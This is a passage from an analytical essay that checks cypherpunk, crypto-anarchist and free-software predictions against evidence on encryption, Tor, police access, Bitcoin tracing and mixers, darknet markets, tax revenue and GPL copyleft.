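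The spread of encryption is weak evidence of demand for it. NSI's *Going Dark* (2019), a report on what encryption means for governments, links new encryption products to users who wanted more privacy after leaks and data thefts. Some users surely did want it. But most WhatsApp users got encryption in an update and would have had to change apps to avoid it. Its three billion users are therefore evidence of how strong a default is, and we can't infer from that number how many people would have chosen encryption.

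The cypherpunks also expected people to hold their own tools, but Narayanan's point about trust still applies. WhatsApp's servers tell each phone which key belongs to which contact, so a dishonest operator could send a false key and read the messages. Users can compare codes to catch this, but few do. Meta can't read the messages as things stand, but it writes the app, distributes the updates and can see who is talking to whom. The impossibility claim has held up well for message content, but the dispersal claim has held up badly because a handful of companies run the services.

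### What people do with access

Barlow thought that national filters would soon fail because people would get around them, which assumes that people want to. The economists Chen and Yang tested that assumption by giving university students in Beijing free accounts with a tool that bypasses Chinese internet censorship and following them for 18 months from 2015 (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, from Stanford's China centre (SCCEI), puts the number of students in the experiment at 1,400, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives 1,800.

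A control group got nothing, a second group got only the account, and a third got the account and four months of encouragement. The encouragement included newsletters about censored stories and quizzes that paid about $2.50 to students who could find the answers in the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

About 56% of the students who got only the account activated it, and this access-only group spent virtually no time on foreign news sites. Encouragement raised activation to about 70%. After the payments stopped, the encouraged students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than the access-only group, or 6.7 minutes more among those actively using the tool. At the end, 23% of the newly exposed students paid $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access.

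Those few minutes apparently left the encouraged students knowing more about current events. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, they also became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving China. But they passed little of this on to other students. In a simple model Chen and Yang based on these results, censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet.

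These were students at elite universities ten years ago, and some may have avoided foreign news for fear of being watched. Even so, the evidence is unusually good because the researchers assigned the accounts at random. It counts against the idea that access is enough, but a little money and some newsletters permanently raised some students' demand for foreign news.

The evidence from Tor covers many more countries. Tor is a free network that passes a user's traffic through at least three volunteer-run relays, each of which knows only its immediate neighbours in the chain. People use it to reach ordinary websites anonymously or to visit onion services, which are sites hidden inside the network. Tor hides who is talking to whom, which end-to-end encryption alone does not do.

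For *The Potential Harms of the Tor Anonymity Network Cluster Disproportionately in Free Countries* (2020), Jardine, Lindner and Owenson collected data from some of Tor's entry relays. They counted visits to onion services as probably illicit and visits to the ordinary web as probably harmless. On an average day, about 6.7% of a country's Tor users visited onion services. Under the ratings of Freedom House, an American democracy group, the share was 7.8% in free countries, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in countries that were not free.

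The method is crude, because the BBC and Facebook run onion services and a fraudster can use Tor to log in to an ordinary bank. But many onion services have been used for crime. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 analysis in which 206 of 1,171 onion services shared such material. The pattern across countries fits Narayanan's view that anonymity tools matter most under oppressive governments, where people need them to reach ordinary news. Still, the gap is only three percentage points, and even in free countries more than nine in ten Tor users were visiting the ordinary web.

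### Did investigators go dark?

Officials predicted the opposite. In July 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Senate that strong encryption without a way in for investigators "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". By 2011 the FBI was calling the problem "going dark", and in 2014 James Comey, then its director, began a public campaign about it.

Peter Swire, who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, and Kenesa Ahmad replied in *"Going Dark" Versus a "Golden Age for Surveillance"* (2011). They accepted that the police had lost some wiretaps, but pointed to three large gains: location data from mobile phones, records of who contacts whom, and huge commercial databases about almost everybody. They thought any agency given the choice would obviously take its powers in 2011, with both the encryption and these records, over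 its powers in 1990, when it met little encryption but had none of the records.

It is a good test, but they applied it in 2011, before WhatsApp encrypted anything. According to the US courts' yearly wiretap figures, investigators encountered encryption in six wiretaps in 2010 and got around it every time. In 2019 they couldn't get around it in more than 400, out of 3,225 that judges had authorised. That figure probably understates the loss, because investigators don't often ask to tap an app they know they can't read.

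The FBI overstated how often encryption kept it out of phones. It said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

Police also learned to hack the devices. EncroChat sold modified phones to about 60,000 people, many of them drug traffickers. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators used the company's servers in France to send out malware that copied messages from the phones, so they didn't have to break the encryption. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests and almost €900 million seized or frozen.

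The FBI ran the Anom encrypted phone network itself. An informant developing a new encrypted phone offered it to the bureau, which arranged for its messaging app to send investigators a readable copy of every message. Criminals bought about 12,000 of the phones and recommended them to each other. By June 2021, when the FBI and its partners in Australia and Europe ended the operation, they had collected 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests.

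These operations offer less reassurance that police can investigate criminals who use ordinary apps. EncroChat and Anom each gathered criminals onto one small company's phones, so the police could justify copying everything. No court in a democracy is likely to let them do that to three billion WhatsApp users, and hacking phones one at a time is slow and expensive.

Officials' strongest argument against encryption concerns child abuse, because the victim often can't report the crime and companies find much of the abuse material by scanning messages. The US clearing house for such reports counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024, down from 36.2 million reports in 2023, and attributed part of the fall to Messenger's switch to encryption by default. *Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders*, a survey of men in three countries,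 found that the odds of using Signal were about four times as high among American offenders as among other American men. The survey doesn't show whether encryption led to more abuse or whether men who were already offending chose private apps, but investigators lose evidence in either case.

Freeh's forecast that encryption would devastate the ability to fight crime was false as he worded it. The US violent-crime rate fell by more than a third between 1997 and 2019. That fall had many causes, but damage as severe as he predicted should have been visible somewhere. A narrower forecast, that police would be unable to read many messages even with a warrant, has come true.

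### Governments turn to the companies

Britain has put legal pressure on the company that stores the data. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage, including backups, on the user's own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most of that data and can hand it over when the law requires. The government served Apple with a secret technical capability notice, an order to preserve Apple's ability to help investigators. Apple began withdrawing the feature from British users in February 2025, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026).

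For almost two years ministers would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases, confirmed it on 19 November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges have yet to rule on whether the notice is lawful and plan to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep an ability it has long had, and that elected governments and judges, not company boards, should make such decisions. Two days after the ruling, people outside Britain could still turn on the feature (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

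British users can still encrypt files themselves before uploading them, which no notice to Apple can prevent. But most won't, so the order left ordinary people with weaker protection, much as the 40-bit export limit did in the 1990s.

The European Union has been arguing since 2022 over a proposal to make messaging services look for child sexual abuse material. The first version covered encrypted messages. A company can't scan those on its servers, so the app would have to check them on the phone before encrypting them. This is called client-side scanning, and it would allow messages to be inspected without breaking the encryption.

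For now the EU has only temporary rules, which let companies scan chats voluntarily until 3 April 2028. These rules exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law too, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports.

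The voluntary scheme's explicit protection for encrypted messages may not last. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal to drop it from Ireland, which chairs the talks between member states. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The European Parliament wants compulsory scanning limited to suspects and opposes making the voluntary scheme permanent. The negotiators had not agreed by 2 December and were due to finish on 8 December.

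### The mathematics underneath

The cypherpunks' case assumed that governments could not defeat the mathematics behind encryption. A government can threaten a company or hack a phone, but laws can't make a hard calculation easy. Narayanan noted that until the 1970s, experience suggested that a codebreaker with enough skill and resources would break any cipher. The new methods of that decade came with clear mathematical evidence of their strength, but no proofs. For instance, nobody has proved that finding Alice's secret number must be hard when the prime is large. Cryptographers believe it is because many skilled people have looked for an easy method and failed to find one.

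On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some of that confidence had been misplaced. In a joint statement, they reported that researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on, during tests of unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there, and correcting a mistake in the code won't fix them.

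The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are designed to withstand future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect Diffie–Hellman or any particular app, or how much an attack would cost.

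Apps can switch to encryption based on different mathematical problems. Signal added post-quantum protection in 2023 and Apple added it to iMessage in 2024, again through updates that most users never noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought AI codebreaking could hardly have come at a better time, because the world was already switching. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems behind encryption at once.

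Cryptographers have had less time to test the new mathematics. That same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate for standardization, and no production system was at risk.

Switching to new encryption methods also doesn't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. If the new weaknesses extend to the methods that protected those messages, anyone with the recordings and the attack can read them. Nobody can recall the recordings, for the same reason nobody could recall PGP.

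## Anonymous trade and untraceable money

Encryption can hide what two people write to each other, but when they trade, the payment normally goes through a bank that knows both their names. Tim May, the cypherpunk who told Wired that his side would win technologically, thought cryptography could replace the bank. He expected courts and tax collectors to lose much of their power too.

### What May predicted

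In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1988) predicted that two people would soon be able to do business without learning each other's legal names, and that relays and encryption would make their dealings untraceable. Most of his other forecasts depend on dealings being untraceable. The table lists each forecast with a score based on the evidence up to 2026.

| Prediction | What should have happened | Verdict |
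|---|---|---|
| People will deal with each other untraceably | Investigators can't connect payments with people | Partly true |
| States will lose the ability to tax | Tax revenue falls as a share of the economy | False |
| States will lose the ability to control trade | Police can't stop online sales of illegal goods | Partly true |
| Secrets will trade freely | Strangers regularly buy state and company secrets | Partly true |
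| Anonymous markets will offer assassinations | People use them to hire killers | False |
| Anonymous markets will offer extortion | Extortionists collect their money online and keep it | Partly true |
| The fences around intellectual property will come down | Owners can no longer make people pay | False |
| All this will be "essentially unstoppable" within ten years | By 1998, digital cash is in wide use and no government can stop it | False |

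May wrote only that the technology would "make possible" markets for assassinations, so a single website might be enough to make his claim true. The table shows whether such markets worked, which is more useful to know.

May expected governments to object that drug dealers and tax evaders would use the technology. He conceded that "many of these concerns will be valid", but thought they would make no difference. *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (May, 1997) added a moral defence: free societies allow locked doors and closed curtains although criminals use them too. The comparison works less well for extortion than for private conversation, because untraceable money can help a blackmailer collect from a stranger on another continent, and a curtain can't.

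### Trade without courts or banks

In May's scheme, a seller's name is a public key. The seller signs messages with the matching private key, so customers can tell they are dealing with the same person as last time without knowing who it is. A seller who has traded honestly under one key for years has a reputation to lose. For large deals, an anonymous escrow agent, who also has a reputation, holds the money until the goods arrive. May expected courts to refuse to enforce these contracts but thought this would be only a slight handicap.

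Reputation keeps people honest only while it is worth more than they could steal. Suppose an anonymous market earns $100,000 a month in fees and holds $5 million of its customers' money in escrow. Its operators would need more than four years to earn honestly what they could steal today. Each police raid on a rival market shortens the time they can expect to stay in business, so law enforcement makes cheating more attractive even in markets where it catches nobody. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest drug markets, disappeared with about $12 million of their users' money.

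The scheme also needed a way to pay. Two years after the cypherpunks began meeting, May still called digital money "probably the weakest link", according to BreakerMag's *The Wild, Baffling, and Sometimes Terrifying History of Crypto-Anarchy* (2018). Digital money is difficult because a digital coin is just a number, which its owner could copy and spend twice.

In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum found a way for a bank to prevent this without learning who spends what. Suppose the bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. A customer picks 31 as the serial number of her coin and 2 as the number that will disguise it. She multiplies 31 by 2³, divides by 33 and sends the bank the remainder, 17. The bank takes a dollar from her account, raises 17 to the power 7, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 8. She divides 8 by 2 and gets 4, which is the bank's signature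 on coin 31. Any shop can check the signature with the public numbers, because 4³ is 64, and dividing 64 by 33 leaves a remainder of 31, the coin's serial number.

When the shop deposits the coin, the bank sees 31 and 4 for the first time. With a suitable disguise, any coin the bank has issued could have produced the 17, so the bank can't tell which customer spent this one. (A real bank would use numbers hundreds of digits long.) The bank still has to keep a list of spent serial numbers and check every new deposit against it.

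So Chaum's cash needed a bank, and governments can regulate banks. In the mid-1990s the law professor Michael Froomkin surveyed the available designs in *Flood Control on the Information Ocean*. Many gave no anonymity, others hid only the payer, and just one let people pay each other directly without a bank or something like one. Deutsche Bank and Mark Twain Bank in Missouri issued versions of Chaum's cash, but few people wanted it. His company, DigiCash, filed for bankruptcy in November 1998, near the end of May's ten-year forecast.

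Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in 2008 and started in January 2009, lets people pay each other electronically without a bank. It replaces the bank's private list of payments with a public one, called the blockchain, which records every Bitcoin payment. Computers called miners gather new payments into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing. The winner adds the next block and earns new coins. Reversing an old payment would require redoing the puzzle for its block and every later block faster than all the other miners together. This lets users agree on which payment came first without trusting anyone in particular.

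No government has managed to shut Bitcoin down. But the path of the money is public in Bitcoin, with only the names left out, whereas Chaum's system hid it from the bank.

### How tracing works

Bitcoin users hold their money at addresses, each with its own private key. Suppose Carol has 0.3 bitcoin at address A, which she earned by selling drugs, and 0.5 at address B, which she bought from an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. She wants a laptop that costs 0.7. Neither address has enough, so her software spends from both in one transaction, which requires both private keys. Anyone can see this on the blockchain and infer that A and B probably have the same owner. The exchange has a copy of Carol's passport. Once investigators subpoena it, they have a name for the owner of address A as well.

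The remaining 0.1 bitcoin goes to a new address, C, as Carol's change. If investigators can work out which output is the change, they can follow her next purchase too.

In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues tested how many addresses these two rules could help identify. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, shops and other services, which let them label 1,070 addresses by hand. They then applied the rules to the whole blockchain, which then held 16 million transactions and 12 million addresses, and could name the service behind more than 1.8 million addresses, about 15% of the total.

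The shared-spending rule is fairly safe, because strangers rarely give each other their private keys. The change rule is riskier. In its first version, about 13% of the supposed change addresses later behaved in ways that change addresses shouldn't. The researchers cut this to 0.17% by making an exception for betting sites that pay winnings back to the same address and by waiting a week before labelling anything. They had no list of true owners, so the percentages count only mistakes that later transactions exposed. Even the improved rule attributed 1.6 million addresses to a single owner, including those of the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road, and the researchers had to tighten it again.

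Companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs now do this commercially, with much larger collections of labelled addresses, and exchanges use their software to check incoming deposits. American courts accept the results. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a service for hiding the origin of bitcoins, and judged the forensic evidence against him reliable enough, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports.

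Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that traceability made Bitcoin unattractive for large-scale money laundering. That may have been right in 2013, but criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Launderers can tolerate having their transactions seen as long as someone will still exchange the coins.

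Finding stolen money also doesn't guarantee getting it back. Woodman (2026), in *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, reported that police and prosecutors in Wisconsin and New York accuse Circle, which issues a digital token worth one dollar, of refusing to help recover victims' money, even under court orders. The dispute in such a case is about what the company has to do, since the cryptography doesn't prevent recovery.

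### Mixers and the people who wrote them

The shared-spending rule fails if strangers deliberately pay in the same transaction. Mixers arrange this, or pool people's coins in some other way, so that nobody can match the money going in with the money coming out. Early mixers worked badly. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tried several, one stole their money and another twice sent them back their own coins, presumably because it had no other customers.

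Later mixers worked much better. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run software as well as record payments. Users deposit a standard amount and later withdraw it to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin app, used its own servers to combine payments from several users.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. Deposits fell sharply at first, but its programs kept running because its developers had given up the power to change them. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction software that nobody owns or controls, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

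It was easier to prosecute the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted his colleague Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of laundering and breaking sanctions. Samourai's founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty to the same licensing offence as Storm, and in November 2025 a judge sentenced them to five and four years in prison respectively. Their mixer had stopped running in April 2024, when police seized its servers.

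The impossibility claim therefore held for Tornado Cash's code but not for its programmers, who could be prosecuted. A developer who wants to write the next mixer has to expect prison or work anonymously, and both prospects probably deter some of the people best able to write one.

The cryptocurrency Monero conceals the amounts and addresses in every payment, which makes it much harder to trace. Regulators have mostly targeted exchanges rather than the software. Several large exchanges have dropped Monero, and from July 2027 EU law will forbid regulated exchanges from handling Monero and similar coins. People will still be able to hold Monero, but they will have fewer places to exchange it for ordinary money.

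### Drugs, secrets, murder and ransom

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the closest anyone had come to May's design. It ran as a hidden site on Tor and accepted only bitcoin. Buyers rated sellers, and the site held payments in escrow. Thousands of strangers used it to trade drugs by post, so the reputation system worked. The FBI closed it in October 2013 and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht, whom a tax investigator had identified by finding his email address in an old forum post. A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

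A successor, Silk Road 2.0, opened about a month after the arrest, and others followed. Police have shown they can find the owners of these markets, but they haven't ended the trade.

The markets for assassinations never worked. In 1995 another cypherpunk, Jim Bell, proposed a public list of officials with a prize for whoever correctly predicted the date of each one's death, but nobody put the plan into practice. Prosecutors said Ulbricht paid for several murders, none of which took place. A later site, Besa Mafia, advertised contract killings and took customers' bitcoins but never carried out a killing. Reputation works in drug markets because a buyer can start with a small order and come back if it is good. It is little use in a market for murder, because few customers would buy more than once and a real killer can't prove past killings without giving the police evidence.

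May tested the market in secrets. In 1993 he anonymously advertised BlackNet, a marketplace for confidential information that used encrypted messages on a public forum. He meant it as a demonstration, but the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory was worried enough to warn its employees, and someone offered to sell him information about the CIA. Stolen passwords and card numbers now sell in bulk online, but state secrets are rarer. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, tried to sell submarine designs to a foreign government for Monero. The buyer was anonymous too, so Toebbe didn't know he was dealing with the FBI. He was sentenced to more than 19 years in prison.

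Intellectual property protection weakened less than May expected. Licensed streaming has largely displaced piracy, and patents remain enforceable. By 2018 May was complaining that companies were filing patents on cryptocurrency ideas the cypherpunks had discussed in the 1990s.

He was much more accurate about extortion. In 1997 he described a criminal who makes threats from a home computer and demands untraceable digital cash, which the victim has to buy. This is a good description of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files by encrypting them until the victim pays. Known ransomware payments reached about $1.25 billion in 2023 and fell by roughly a third the next year.

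May was wrong about why the extortionists get away with it. He thought the payment would be untraceable, but most gangs ask for bitcoin, which can be traced. After the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoins in May 2021, the FBI followed the money and recovered almost 64 of them within a month. The gangs' best protection is to live in a country whose government is on their side and won't arrest them. The same applies to the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, the $6.4 billion taken from the exchange Binance in October 2026. According to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), investigators traced a link to North Korea, where nobody can serve a warrant.

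The total amount of illicit cryptocurrency is hard to estimate because analysts can count only the money that reaches addresses they have identified. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, a year after it was first published. Estimates for 2025 are a little over $150 billion, or roughly 1% of cryptocurrency activity, and will probably rise too.

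Much of the 2025 figure has little to do with crypto-anarchy. TRM Labs' *Crypto crime* (2026) attributes $72 billion to one rouble-backed token, A7A5, and another $39 billion to wallets connected with A7, the Russian payments company behind it. Western governments forbid these payments and the Russian government encourages them, so they are poor evidence that individuals are escaping from states. Part of the increase came from new sanctions and better identification of addresses.

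### The tax test

May's most important claim was that states would lose the power to tax. In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, he expected tax avoidance to be a major attraction of "Swiss banks in cyberspace". If many people had avoided tax this way, tax revenue should have fallen as a share of the economy.

Across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, average tax revenue has not fallen as a share of GDP since 1990. It was 30.8% in 1990 and 34.1% in 2024, the highest on record, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The 2024 figure is preliminary, and the two averages aren't fully comparable because data for nine of today's 38 members begin only after 1990. A later OECD chapter, *Tax revenue context*, describes the average as broadly stable since 1990, at around 33–34%.

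Personal income tax fell from 9.3% of GDP in 1990 to 8.2% in 2023 while value-added tax rose, but the fall came too early to support May's argument. Income tax was already down to 7.2% in 2010, when Bitcoin was a year old and almost worthless, and has risen since. These figures are consistent with a good deal of evasion by cryptocurrency holders, which higher taxes on everybody else could hide, but not with the collapse that the manifesto implied.

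Governments collect most of their money through firms. Employers deduct income tax before paying wages, and shops add sales taxes to the price, so whether an employee owns bitcoins makes little difference to tax collection. May saw this by 1997, when he called untraceable salaries far-fetched for "the next decade or two" and guessed that the effects on tax would take decades. His forecast was much more careful than the manifesto's, but nearly three decades have passed since he made it.

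Tax authorities are starting to require exchanges to report on their customers, as employers and banks already do. American exchanges must report their customers' sales, starting with those made in 2025. Under an international standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, exchanges in dozens of countries began collecting similar information in January 2026, and governments plan to start sharing it in 2027. These rules don't cover people who keep their own keys and trade only with each other.

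Some wealthy holders have escaped punishment by other means. Prosecutors charged Roger Ver, an early promoter known as "Bitcoin Jesus", in one of the largest cryptocurrency tax cases ever. *How “Bitcoin Jesus” Avoided Prison* (Asher-Schapiro and Redden, 2026) reports that he avoided prison after hiring a lawyer with close connections to the Trump administration. *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026) reports that President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty over money laundering on his exchange. Neither case supports the impossibility claim, because the government caught both men and then chose to let them off. McKenzie (2026), in *The Anti-Corruption Agenda Must Address Cryptocurrency’s Role*, blames a surge in cryptocurrency crime on that kind of leniency and thinks Congress might still reverse it.

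### Why people went back to companies

Anyone can run Bitcoin's software and keep their own keys instead of using an exchange, and the failures of early services gave people good reasons to. By 2013 the two most popular online wallet services had closed after thefts, and in 2014 the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins, but most people continued to trust companies with their coins.

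Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded Signal, explained why in *My First Impressions of Web3* (2022), an essay on blockchain applications. His main premise was that "people don't want to run their own servers, and never will". A phone can't hold a whole blockchain or stay connected all day, so apps get the blockchain's contents from a company's server, usually without checking them. He found that almost all of them relied on two such companies. He also argued that a company can improve its product faster than a scattered group can agree to change a shared standard, so even users who could manage without the company end up preferring it.

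Marlinspike tested this by making a digital artwork, or NFT, that looked different depending on which site displayed it. OpenSea, the largest marketplace, removed it from its listings. Although the blockchain still recorded him as the owner, the artwork then also disappeared from his wallet, because the wallet app got its information from OpenSea.

His examples came from Ethereum, and Bitcoin is somewhat easier to use independently, since its full software runs on an ordinary laptop. But few of its users do so, for practical rather than ideological reasons. Losing a private key means losing the money for good, whereas an exchange can reset a forgotten password.

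This also explains why May was wrong to insist in 1997 that digital cash had no "middle ground" between complete freedom from regulation and a total state. Bitcoin has been in that middle ground for years, because its payments need nobody's permission but most users at some point go through a company that has checked their identity.

### Only delayed?

Some advocates still expect the predictions to come true. *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025) opens with the manifesto's closing line and describes nation states as a technology nearly 380 years old, about the same age as the mechanical adding machine. Hope and Ludlow expect people to replace nation states with something better. They think most discussion of blockchains has focused too much on money, and that the important use will be to help communities govern themselves, with records that nobody can alter and agreements that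 run as software.

The comparison with the adding machine works only if the replacement does the same job. Hope and Ludlow give the example of a gold mine, which needs someone to record who owns it, settle disputes and enforce the decisions. A blockchain could record ownership very well, but it can't remove an armed trespasser. They don't deny that someone has to do that, and they devote a chapter to the limits of blockchain government, including the point that nothing is completely decentralised. Their position is therefore more reasonable than May's, but it is also harder to test, because they can always say that the change is still coming.

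In October 2018, two months before he died, May said that Bitcoin had moved far from its cypherpunk roots and that regulation was turning the technology into a tool for "a surveillance state, a dossier society", according to The Next Web's *Legendary cypherpunk declares cryptocurrency is failing its creators* (2018). He hadn't changed his mind about its purpose, and said the excitement had been about getting round controls to allow things like Silk Road, "not just another PayPal".

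## Free software licences and who gained power from them

Free software has spread much further than Bitcoin. Richard Stallman wrote a licence for it that was meant to stop companies from taking it away from its users, but companies have still gained a great deal of power from it, mostly in ways the licence allows.

### How copyleft works

Stallman defines free software as software that gives its users four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on their changed versions. Users must also be able to get the source code, because changing a program is hardly practical without it.

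A programmer could let everyone copy and change a program by giving up the copyright, but then a company could improve the program and keep the new source code secret. Copyleft prevents that. Suppose Ana writes a program. She automatically owns the copyright, so nobody else may copy or change the program without her permission. She gives everybody permission through the GNU General Public License (GPL), on the condition that anyone who distributes the program, changed or not, passes on the same permission and the source code. If Ben's company adds a feature and sells the new version, it can charge what it likes, but it has to offer the source code and let customers give copies away. If it refuses, it loses its permission to use Ana's code, and she can sue it for copyright infringement.

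In *Anarchism Triumphant*, Moglen (1999) wrote that the GPL uses copyright "to counterfeit the phenomena of anarchism". He described the result as a commons "to which anyone may add but from which no one may subtract". Moglen was the unpaid general counsel of the Free Software Foundation, which grew out of Stallman's project.

This kind of anarchism depends on courts to enforce its licences. A Munich court enforced the GPL in 2004, and the first American suit followed in 2007, against the electronics firm Monsoon Multimedia (FOSS Force, 2025). Moglen, who had predicted the death of copyright eight years earlier, ran the Software Freedom Law Center, which represented the programmers in their suit for copyright infringement.

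Stallman recognised that free software relied on copyright to keep its code out of proprietary products. When Sweden's Pirate Party proposed cutting copyright to five years, he objected in 2009 that companies could then put five-year-old free code into their own products, while their own old code would stay secret because they had never published it. He suggested pairing the shorter term with a rule requiring companies to deposit their source code for release when the copyright ran out.

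### The predictions of 1985 and 1999

In the GNU Manifesto, Stallman predicted that volunteers could replace the Unix operating system because it consisted of hundreds of small utilities. Each had a fixed specification, so people who never met could write parts that fitted together. He thought the kernel, the core that manages the hardware, would need "a small, tight group". GNU's own kernel has never been ready for general use. Volunteers instead completed the system with the Linux kernel, which Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released in 1991. Thousands of strangers improved it over the internet, a method Stallman had thought unsuitable for a kernel.

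Moglen went much further. He pointed out that every digital work is a long number, and that the law treats some of these numbers as copyrighted, some as patented and some as trade secrets, although nobody can tell which are which by looking at them. He thought such rules would cause endless disputes and eventually collapse. The abstract of *Anarchism Triumphant* called free software the first step in "the withering away of the intellectual property system".

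This argument is weak because the law often treats identical things differently. A stolen banknote looks just like an honestly earned one, but a court tells them apart by asking where they came from, and it can do the same with copies of a song.

Moglen's argument about motives was better. Economists had told him that nobody would write sophisticated programs only to give them away, and he replied that connected people create things for each other without needing payment. His best evidence came from Vinod Vallopillil, who assessed Linux for Microsoft in 1998. Vallopillil found that his copy lacked a networking program, so he downloaded one that an engineer at another firm had written, with instructions by a programmer in Hungary. He soon saw how to improve it and called the feeling "exhilarating and addictive", though he apparently never sent in the improvement.

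| Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stallman, 1985: everyone will be able to get good system software free | Anyone can download Linux and run it on an ordinary computer | True |
| Stallman, 1985: companies will no longer compete over operating systems | Mostly so on servers, but Microsoft, Apple and Google still compete on desktops and phones | Partly true |
| Stallman, 1985: companies can make a profit from support for free programs | IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which does this | True |
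| Stallman, 1985: users will not be at the mercy of whoever owns the source code | True for people who can hire programmers and run the result | Partly true |
| Moglen, 1999: record companies will soon offer nothing that isn't better for free | Their worldwide revenue fell by about 40% by 2014, then grew to $29.6 billion in 2024 | False |
| Moglen, 1999: the industry's new copy-protection scheme, SDMI, will collapse | It stopped work in 2001 | True |
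| Moglen, 1999: the Chinese Communist Party may be hard to find in 25 years | It still rules China and has about 100 million members | False |

Stallman also expected that programmers would earn less if nobody could charge for copies of software. American software developers had a median salary of about $133,000 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers, but this doesn't show he was wrong, because people can still charge for copies.

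Moglen wrote that the media owners' reign was nearly over unless they had technology that restricted what users could do and enough surveillance to log and charge every reader. Streaming services come close to this exception, since they record every song a customer plays and stop working when the customer stops paying, so the exception described what happened better than his main prediction did. He also conceded that the legal collapse might take two generations, or until about the middle of the century.

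### Who uses the software and who writes it

Moglen cited an estimate of 7.5 million Linux systems worldwide in 1998. All of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run Linux since November 2017, according to the TOP500 list. The survey firm W3Techs finds Linux on more than half of the websites whose operating system it can identify. By StatCounter's figures for 2025, about 70% of smartphones use Android, which is built on the Linux kernel, but only about 4% of desktop computers run a Linux system.

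In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of the open-source programs that businesses use, which they identified from scans of websites and of the code inside companies' products. Writing those programs once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses one had to write its own replacement, the total would be about $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,000 times as much.

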